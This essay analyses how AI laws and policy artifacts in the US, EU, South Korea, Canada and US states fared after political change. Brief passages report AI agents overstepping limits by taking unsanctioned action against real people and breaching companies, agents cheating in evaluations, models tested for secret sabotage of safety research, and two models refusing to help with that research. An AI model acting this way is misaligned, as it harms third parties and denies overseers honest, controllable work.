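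Governments meeting in Seoul announced an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By the end of 2025 its members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has kept meeting, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI, members continued to work there on common practices for evaluating models. NIST has published the network's guidance under the new name, which suggests the United States still takes part.

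The word "safety" has lasted better in the title of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The full editions of January 2025 and February 2026 both had "AI Safety" in the title, although the United States reportedly did not back the 2026 edition. The British institute, which dropped the word from its own name, has coordinated the report throughout. Bengio and the other scientists who write the report have less reason than a minister to change its title after an election.

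### Did the work narrow towards security?

People who distinguish the two words usually use "security" to mean protection against someone who intends harm, such as a hacker or a terrorist. "Safety" also covers harm that nobody intended, including harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If the institutes had taken their new names literally, they would have stopped studying unintended harm.

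UK AISI, the British institute, kept working on safety after it was renamed in February 2025. In March it set out its approach to both misuse and loss of control, and in April it announced 20 "Systemic Safety" grants. Its partnership with Google DeepMind covers the monitoring of models' written reasoning. In an April 2026 study, summarised by the website Nexairi Mentis, its researchers tested whether four models would secretly sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case, though two Claude models often openly refused to help with the research. An institute concerned only with hackers and terrorists would have had little reason to run this study. Later that year, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

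The evidence for narrowing is stronger in the United States. The 2024 joint tests covered biology, software development and hacking, but the 2026 Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. That comparison is slightly unfair, since the 2026 assessment was preliminary and Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the testers could run. Biological and chemical weapons also remain in the centre's mission. But the centre may lead only unclassified evaluations, and Executive Order 14409 gave the classified test of hacking ability to the NSA. The centre therefore has less control over hacking evaluations, the subject it publishes on most.

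The American centre still works on some problems that researchers would have called safety in 2023. Besides the October practices, it has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. This work fits fairly easily under the new heading, because an agent breaking into another company's system is a security incident for that company, whatever caused the agent to do it.

Both governments dropped or played down bias and the effects of AI on individual rights. OMB cut similar subjects from its rules on the government's own AI. Unequal treatment by a hiring tool is hard to describe as a national security problem, so a change from "safety" to "security" leaves no place for that work even when the rest continues.

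### Attempts to put the American centre in statute

The centre's supporters have tried since 2024 to protect it with a law. A bipartisan House task force recommended doing so in the last Congress, and its co-leader, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has pursued the idea since, as MeriTalk reported. His AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would establish the centre by amending the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also contains the definition of AI and the duty to maintain NIST's risk framework. The bill has five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

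The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Members disagreed mainly about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

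Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have included the centre in a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would certify outside auditors, which large frontier developers would have to hire. This would give the centre its first part in enforcing binding rules. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, and opponents of that could block the whole package, a risk the separate bill avoids.

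Other members have put the idea in their own bills. One from April 2026 would have the centre develop standards for the "reliability, robustness, security, and safety" of AI, according to BillTrack50's summary, *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). No bill to establish the centre appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Any not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

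A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre on their own authority, and agencies with a statutory basis have historically been about half as likely to end as those without one. It would not guarantee funding, because an authorisation only permits later spending. The more pressing problems at present are the vacant director's post and White House influence over what the centre publishes, and a statute would not necessarily fix either.

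### Why the word was easier to remove than the work

The unanimous committee vote suggests that testing models for dangerous abilities has support in both parties. In Republican politics, "safety" had come to stand more narrowly for Biden's order and the regulation and supposed censorship that Lutnick complained about. Removing the word let the administration reject those things while keeping tests it found useful. The change also caused little disruption, since companies could sign agreements with the same office and its old web address, which contains "aisi", still works.

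A neutral name offers little protection, however. The Trump administration itself chose the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", then replaced it about 16 months later. Obernolte's bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would restore "AI", since Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" does not apply to statutes.

The word "safety" may also return. Democrats will take over the majority when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and two days after the November election the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called for "AI safety standards" (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). People who want the testing to continue under either party have good reason to describe it by what the testers measure, such as whether a model can break into a network. Those who care about bias have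 a harder choice, because the administration objects to the plain description of their work.

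## Do statutes hold when governments change?

Legislators have repealed only one of the best-known AI statutes, Colorado's, while the governor who signed it was still in office. The others are still law, though several have lost an early deadline or some of their stricter terms. Canada's bill never became law.

| Law | Passed | Political change since | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
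| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | President removed; rival party won the presidency in June 2025 | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | Never | Prime minister resigned; same party won the 2025 election | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | European Parliament moved to the right in June 2024 | Partly in effect; main "high-risk" duties postponed to December 2027 |
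| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Same governor; hostile federal administration from January 2025 | Replaced before it took effect; the new law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Same governor; federal administration already hostile | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Same governor; federal administration already hostile | Amended in 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 |

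Only South Korea and the EU had a change of government or majority after passing a law. The three American states instead show how well a state law withstands a hostile national government.

### South Korea: the law survived, with its fines on hold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election in June. The Act still took effect on schedule, on 22 January 2026.

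South Korea's AI Basic Act survived a constitutional crisis, but this was an easier test than it sounds because the new government did not dislike the law. The Act merged 19 bills, and 260 of the 264 members who took part in the vote supported it. Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly and had helped to write the Act.

Even so, a member of the new ruling party proposed in April 2025 postponing the duties by three years. The government made a milder concession, putting fines on hold for at least a year. The fines were already small, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000).

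심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that officials spent the first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act on guidance instead of punishment, and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called this a model for other countries. Praise from a company the law regulates does not suggest strict enforcement, although AWS may also value clear instructions.

The Assembly has since added to the Act. According to 김, amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying. The amendments also provide help for people who have difficulty using AI. Neither addition reduces developers' duties. Companies were still complaining that they could not tell which systems count as "high-impact".

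### Canada: a bill that ran out of time

Justin Trudeau's government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote Canada's privacy law. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations. Critics objected to the missing definition, and the government proposed long amendments in late 2023. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every government bill that had not passed, including C-27.

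Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) failed without being voted down and without a change of governing party. Trudeau's Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, whose AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said that Canada would put less weight on regulation and more on getting people to use AI. No replacement of similar scope appears to have become law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act was already law by then, so critics who wanted to weaken it had to get amendments through the Parliament and the Council.

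### The EU: postponing the largest set of duties

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, three months before an election that strengthened right-wing parties. The Commission proposed the Act and later proposed postponing parts of it, both times under Ursula von der Leyen, who stayed on as Commission president after the election.

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring began in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The largest set of duties, on high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause.

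The Commission offered most of that in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready. The latest start date would be December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, now advises insurers on how to use the 16 extra months before December 2027.

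The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the standards were unfinished. The original Act did not make the August 2026 date depend on them, but supporters of the Act who wanted workable duties could accept this reason and vote for the delay along with people who wanted weaker duties.

The Commission's version would also have given the standards committees some influence over when the law began, and many of the companies represented on them would benefit from a later start. There is no evidence that anyone worked slowly on purpose, but fixed dates remove the temptation to do so. The standards may still not be ready in 2027, and if they are late again, the same argument for delay will be available.

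The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. In July 2025, a few weeks before the rules began to apply, experts convened by the Commission finished a code of practice for developers to follow. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers in August 2026, when duties to tell people about AI-generated content also began. Fines for developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

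The Omnibus also proposed to weaken one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies have had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to drop this duty and have governments encourage such training instead.

### Colorado: replaced before it began

Colorado's AI Act faced problems within the state before the federal government took an interest in it. Governor Jared Polis had misgivings when he signed it in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they delayed its start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A working group then released a narrower framework on 17 March 2026.

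By that time Trump had criticised the Act in his December 2025 order on state AI laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the Act was the only state AI law the order singled out. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department said the Act forced companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

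Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the judge shielded companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also let xAI wait to make that request until 28 days after the state finished its rules for the law or any replacement.

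Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and the Senate passed it on 7 May, according to the law firm Proskauer. Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 Act was due to start. The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the yearly impact assessment. Developers must still give their customers documentation, and companies must tell people when software has materially influenced an important decision. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

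Suppose a landlord uses scoring software that wrongly marks down applicants who have moved often. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to check for such problems every year. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that software played a part and can challenge the result. That helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but it does much less about a pattern across hundreds of applications, because no single applicant can see it.

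The Trump administration made nearly the opposite choice when it rewrote the rules for federal agencies, keeping the impact assessments but dropping the duty to tell people about the software.

Colorado's new law is broader than the old one in one respect. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which does not have to infer anything from its inputs. Marmor and colleagues say that a program that only checks whether an answer is within an accepted range would qualify. The law could therefore cover a fixed formula of the kind that probably falls outside the EU's definition of AI.

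Opposition within the state would probably have narrowed the Act even without federal pressure. The first postponement came four months before Trump's order, the working group published its framework before xAI sued, and the new law passed by a wide margin in a legislature that Democrats controlled. But the lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention came just before the replacement bill, which suggests that they also mattered, perhaps by making legislators hurry.

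The Trump administration was still targeting Colorado's old Act two months after its repeal, in a July federal proposal that mentioned the Act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The new law's start is uncertain. Weiser must adopt rules for it by 1 January 2027. He published a draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Technology and banking groups have objected that the rules may conflict with existing laws and leave too little time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

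The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that xAI's case could delay the law. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last possible day, xAI can wait until late January to ask for an injunction, and the judge will need time to rule. If the court's pause covers the new law too, Colorado could be unable to penalise anyone under it for months after it takes effect.

### The December 2025 order and its missed deadlines

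Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. This normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and a president cannot do it by order alone. A court can also strike down a state law that breaks the federal Constitution.

The White House first tried to get a pause on state AI laws through Congress. In the summer of 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from a budget bill, even though its sponsors had already cut it from ten years to five, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That December, House Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the yearly defence bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that an executive order was then "back in play".

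Trump signed the order on 11 December. The text in the Federal Register (2025) sets several agencies to work:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce also had to make states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows.
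- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.

A Justice Department memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created the task force on time. The other agencies missed their deadline of 11 March, and Commerce had still not published its list in late June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise. There is no clear sign that it has done so since.

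Much of the plan has been held up because Commerce has not published its list of state laws. The order ties the broadband penalty to the laws on that list, and the communications commission's 90 days begin only when the list is published. States have passed more AI laws in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published six months after the order. Connecticut adopted one in June that covers hiring software, chatbots and frontier models, and its first duties began on 1 October, according to Mills.

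The threat of losing billions of dollars in broadband money may still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, and there would be no record of that. But the next president can revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

Companies do not always win against state laws. xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images, and in September 2026 a federal judge refused for the second time to suspend it. The judge accepted that the state had an interest in curbing such images, and doubted that xAI feared serious harm, since it had waited almost three months to sue (ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Minnesota defended its law, whereas Colorado agreed to a pause. The comparison is imperfect, because few people will defend fake nude images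 in public and Colorado's legislators were already preparing to replace their law.

### Preemption bills in Congress

The administration published the outline of a national framework in March 2026. Hayden writes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) that the administration defended the plan by pointing to "woke" state laws such as Colorado's Act and New York's RAISE Act. The label doesn't fit the RAISE Act well, because that law is about catastrophic risks from frontier models and has little to do with discrimination.

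In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released their draft of the broader bill that would also put the government's AI testing centre into statute. It would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

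That wording would probably stop California and New York from enforcing most of their frontier laws. Colorado's new law might be largely unaffected, because it mostly concerns companies that use AI to make decisions. The state rules for developers could still survive in substance. If the federal duties resembled California's, developers would keep publishing much the same documents but send them to a different government. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

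Senators were discussing a stricter bill. A September draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

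A federal law that preempted state rules but included a power to block models would be stronger than anything a state has passed. However, a single later majority in Congress could then remove all the rules. At present, an opponent of frontier regulation has to win separately in several states.

Democrats won November's elections to Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to continue but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

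### California and New York: modest laws that held

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over it. According to Mills, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in 2026, which lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI companies' safety claims. In September he also told state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which may expand reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

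There is less evidence that California enforces SB 53. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The attorney general does not seem to have brought a public case against any developer under the law.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, then asked Commerce to put their own states' laws on its list, as S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. In their letter, published by Evans's office, they argue that general laws already protect consumers from many of the risks of AI.

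By then New York had removed the RAISE Act's toughest terms without any involvement from Congress. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators promised amendments, which removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

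*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern in other states. The strictest frontier bills failed, and the modest ones that became law matched what the industry was already doing. Several large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so they had to change little to comply. SB 53 has held up well against federal pressure so far, but developers have also had few reasons to ask for its removal.

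### Repeal and the quieter ways to weaken a law

Governments have weakened these statutes in three ways besides repeal, and counting only repeals would miss most of what has happened to them. The three ways differ in who has to act and in how easily a later government can undo them.

Postponing a duty takes a new law in both Colorado and the EU, so it is nearly as hard to pass as a repeal. It attracts less opposition, because nobody has to say the duty was a mistake. It can also push a duty past the next election. The EU's high-risk duties will now start after the French presidential election of April 2027, and Colorado's new law begins in the month that Polis leaves office. Each new start date gives opponents another chance to change the law. Colorado's legislators postponed their Act and then replaced it.

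Non-enforcement is easier than repeal, since the officials in charge can often decide on it alone. South Korea has openly put fines on hold for a stated minimum period, and the US Commerce Department similarly chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Non-enforcement is also easier to reverse. A new minister in Seoul could start fining companies without the Assembly's approval, while a government that wanted to restore Colorado's 2024 Act would have to pass it again.

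Some companies may obey an unenforced law, particularly if they expect enforcement later. That makes the effect of the first year of South Korea's law hard to judge. The hold on fines may have helped the law to last if companies used the time to build labelling and risk procedures. If they waited to see whether fines would ever come, the law has stayed in force but has so far changed little in practice.

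A legislature can remove the strictest part of a law by amendment and keep the law's name. New York's legislature did this to the RAISE Act. Anyone who checked only whether the Act still existed would count it as a complete success. Colorado went much further and called the result a new law, though the replacement kept several of the old duties. Whether a change counts as an amendment or a repeal therefore depends partly on how it is drafted.

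There is little evidence on budgets. None of the six cases clearly shows a government underfunding a law to weaken it, but a small cut to an enforcement office would rarely make the news. Many EU governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in their countries, and inspections cannot begin without those authorities, but the delay may have been ordinary slowness.

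### At what point does a law become hard to remove?

Once a bill is enacted, it stays in force unless legislators act to change it, whereas a bill that has not passed, such as AIDA, lapses when the session ends. This helps explain why South Korea's Act survived a year of political turmoil and why state AI laws remained in force after two attempts in Congress to block them failed. Colorado's Act, however, did not survive even though it had been enacted.

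The date duties begin seems to matter more. Every deep cut to these six laws affected duties that had not yet started: Colorado's duty of care, the EU's high-risk rules and New York's ban on releasing dangerous models. The EU offers the best comparison because the same institutions were amending a single statute. They postponed duties that had not started but kept the bans and the main duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun.

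A plausible reason is that before a duty starts, companies know roughly what it will cost them, but nobody has yet benefited from it. Once it has started, companies have paid for lawyers and new procedures, and those that complied do not want rivals excused. Officials have jobs that depend on the law, and some of the public has begun to use it.

However, the duties that started first may have been the easier ones. The EU's early bans covered practices such as social scoring, which most companies had no plans for. The high-risk duties affect far more firms and lacked standards. California's law started quickly and required little. Low compliance costs could explain both why these duties started early and why they survived. If so, moving up the start date of a law that is expensive to comply with would not protect it much.

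Compliance seems to protect a rule less than the rule's defenders might hope. Makers of clinical software had been publishing model cards for well over a year when the US health department decided to abolish the requirement. They had paid to set up the disclosures, but updating them would have cost money every year. The requirement came from a regulation, not a statute, so its repeal shows only that compliance alone does not protect a rule. The Commission's proposal to drop the staff-training duty suggests that a statutory duty already in effect can be at risk too.

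Colorado's and New York's laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress takes office. If Congress then takes up preemption, developers will have complied with California's SB 53 for a year but will have barely begun complying with New York's law. A federal law that overrode both would be evidence against the idea that a year of compliance protects a statute. A federal law that copied California's duties would be more consistent with that idea, since Congress would have kept what companies were already doing.

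## What explains which artifacts last?

Compliance alone does not explain which artifacts last, as the repeal of the model cards showed. Political scientists have proposed other explanations, mostly from studying welfare programmes, tax laws and financial regulation. Seven of these are relevant to AI, but the cases contradict several of the seven.

### Seven candidate causes

Legal form affects how hard an artifact is to reverse. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that the winners of a legislative fight can design procedures that keep their policy in place after they lose power, which is known as deck-stacking. If this is right, statutes should outlast regulations, and regulations should outlast guidance and executive orders. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, object that the losers often get some of their own preferences into the law,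 and that later decisions can cancel the original design.

An artifact may also last because other texts depend on it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes path dependence as a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it harder to turn back. If the same holds for legal texts, a definition should become harder to remove with every order, memo and contract that cites it, because anyone who deletes it has to revise all of them.

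Pierson's earlier paper, *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), identifies two mechanisms of policy feedback, the ways a policy changes the politics around it. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they supply information that shapes how people interpret politics. The timing of benefits also matters. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was running within a year of its passage in 1965. The Social Security pension programme began collecting tax in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942, which left it with few defenders. Congress moved the start date to 1940 and later made the benefits more generous.

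Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* adds that lasting reforms destroy the existing policy subsystem, roughly the agencies and interest groups that ran the old policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. For AI, these theories predict that a duty will last if it has already begun, if an organised group gains from it, and if its opponents have lost the institutions they would use to fight it.

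Politicians most readily credit authorship by both parties when explaining why policy lasts. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who drafted the bipartisan federal AI bill, say that policy for AI "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Maltzman and Shipan's findings on divisive laws give this some support. But laws passed by large majorities can still be repealed. Congress overwhelmingly passed an expansion of Medicare in 1988 and repealed it by large margins about a year later, after opponents falsely claimed that every older person would have to pay the top premium of $800.

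Association with one political camp is a separate cause from single-party authorship, because one party can write a policy without it becoming a partisan symbol. If this association matters, we should expect a new government to remove whatever its supporters connect with its opponents, even if it doesn't object to the content. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist David Mayhew, who points out that parties exist to generate messages and mobilise voters. A party that is still angry about a defeat therefore has a reason to keep fighting.

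A text copied in several jurisdictions should be more likely to last, because no single government can repeal every copy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". IAPP's *The new frontier* describes a "Sacramento Effect" in New York, which introduced amendments in January 2026 to match California's law and adopted them in March.

Finally, an incident can renew demand for a policy. In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, long periods of stability end suddenly when attention shifts, so a policy that one government dropped could return after a scare. But laws that begin in a crisis can become vulnerable once the crisis passes. Patashnik and Zelizer expected that once markets recovered, opponents of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms would argue that the country no longer needed them.

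### The cases compared

The scores below describe each artifact just before a new or hostile government could act on it, or before legislators cut it back. "Later" means the factor appeared only afterwards, and a question mark means too little evidence. An artifact is hard to reverse if only a legislature can remove it, and partly hard to reverse if it is a regulation or if a statute requires something like it.

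| Artifact | Outcome | Hard to reverse | Other texts rely on it | Users have invested | Both sides backed it | Tied to one camp | Copies elsewhere | Incident renewed demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutory definition of AI | Kept | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Kept, under revision | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | Partly | No | No |
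| Generative AI Profile | Kept | No | Later | ? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | Kept, with cuts | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Federal inventory of AI uses | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| US model-testing centre | Kept, renamed | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Later |
| Chip performance thresholds | Kept, licensing relaxed | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | ? | No |
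| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Kept, fines on hold | Yes | Later | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Kept | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Partly | Later | No |
| Developer reporting duties, with the 10^26 threshold | Ended | No | No | No | No | Yes | Later | Later |
| Model cards for clinical software | Repealed | Partly | No | Yes | No | ? | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
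| Guidance on hiring software | Withdrawn | No | No | ? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Replaced before it began | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Bipartisan support and reliance by other texts best fit the pattern of which artifacts lasted. Five of the ten that lasted had clear support from both sides, compared with one of the six that did not last. Other texts clearly relied on five of the ten and none of the six. Both results need caution, since a policy that Trump kept looks bipartisan partly because he kept it, and drafters prefer to cite texts they already expect to last. Some reliance also began only after the artifact had survived. Texas wrote the Generative AI Profile into law after Trump had revoked the order behind it, so the Texas clause cannot explain why the profile survived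 January 2025.

How hard an artifact is to reverse only partly explains whether it lasts. All three federal artifacts that only Congress can remove have survived. But the Cybersecurity Framework, the profile and the testing centre lasted without that protection, and Colorado's legislators replaced a statute. Statutes have so far stopped presidents from removing an artifact, but the legislature that passed a statute can still undo it.

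The model cards contradict the simplest version of the feedback theory, in which companies defend whatever they have paid for. Patashnik and Zelizer's account can explain the failure, because the many people who each gain a little from a reform rarely organise to defend it. Software makers bore the cost of the cards, while the benefits went to doctors and patients who each had little at stake. The testing centre differs because it offers AI developers benefits such as outside tests of their models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

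Association with Biden does not separate the two groups, since it applies to three of the ten survivors and three of the six losses. It better predicts what a new government will change within an artifact it keeps. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the testing centre's name and "equity" from the rules for agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order on early access to models, still presents the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement.

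Renewed demand revived the testing of models before release, but not the reports on training plans. The testing also came back in a weaker form than officials had first considered. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts of the June order asked for 90 days of early access, while the signed version asked for 30. The scheme was still voluntary when officials completed it in August, although rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CSIS notes that the testing centre also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI around the time of the Mythos release.

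### One order, several outcomes

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order all at once. The developer reporting duties ended, while the rules for agencies' own AI, the Generative AI Profile and the testing centre all survived in some form. Hostility to Biden's policies cannot explain these different outcomes, because the order's parts all had the same author and date.

Legal form partly explains which artifacts lasted, since a statute required guidance on agencies' AI and none required the developers' reports. But the profile and the testing centre lasted even though no statute protected them and officials could have ended either without asking Congress.

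Usefulness to the new administration helps to explain why the rules for agencies survived, and it fits the other parts too. Officials worried about Chinese models needed people who could test them. The profile was less useful to officials, but leaving it online took almost no effort. The reporting duties made work for companies that the administration had promised to free from regulation. This explanation resembles Pierson's, with the government itself as the beneficiary. But it is easy to fit to any outcome after the event, so it needs testing on a future handover, with predictions written down beforehand.

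### One number in two legal systems

The threshold of 10^26 operations lapsed in federal policy and is now law in California. The number and most of the wording are the same, so its technical merits cannot explain the difference. California's version differs in three other ways. It is in a statute instead of an executive order, it operates under a Democratic state government instead of a Republican federal one, and it triggers a duty to publish safety documents instead of a duty to report training plans.

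Under Trump, the Treasury still uses training compute to determine which investments in Chinese AI to restrict, and the draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, uses a threshold of 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model. Republicans therefore have no general objection to compute thresholds. The remaining possible explanations are the legal form and the attached duty, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

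Newsom signed California's copy eight months after the federal original was revoked, too late to save the original, but the copy kept a working definition in force for later drafters to use. Future of Privacy Forum finds that the federal draft largely follows the state laws' definitions, so the definition could remain in force even if the draft overrode those laws.

The threshold may not spread further. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would require developers to let the government test their models but would not require approval before release. If it passed, federal law would impose a stronger duty than Biden's without using his threshold.

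### Durability or weakness?

Artifacts may last simply because they require little of anyone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made the classic form of this argument about treaties. Other scholars had observed that states generally comply with international agreements despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was not the key to cooperation. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high, but argued that states often write treaties that require little of them, so high compliance is poor evidence about how much enforcement a demanding treaty would need.

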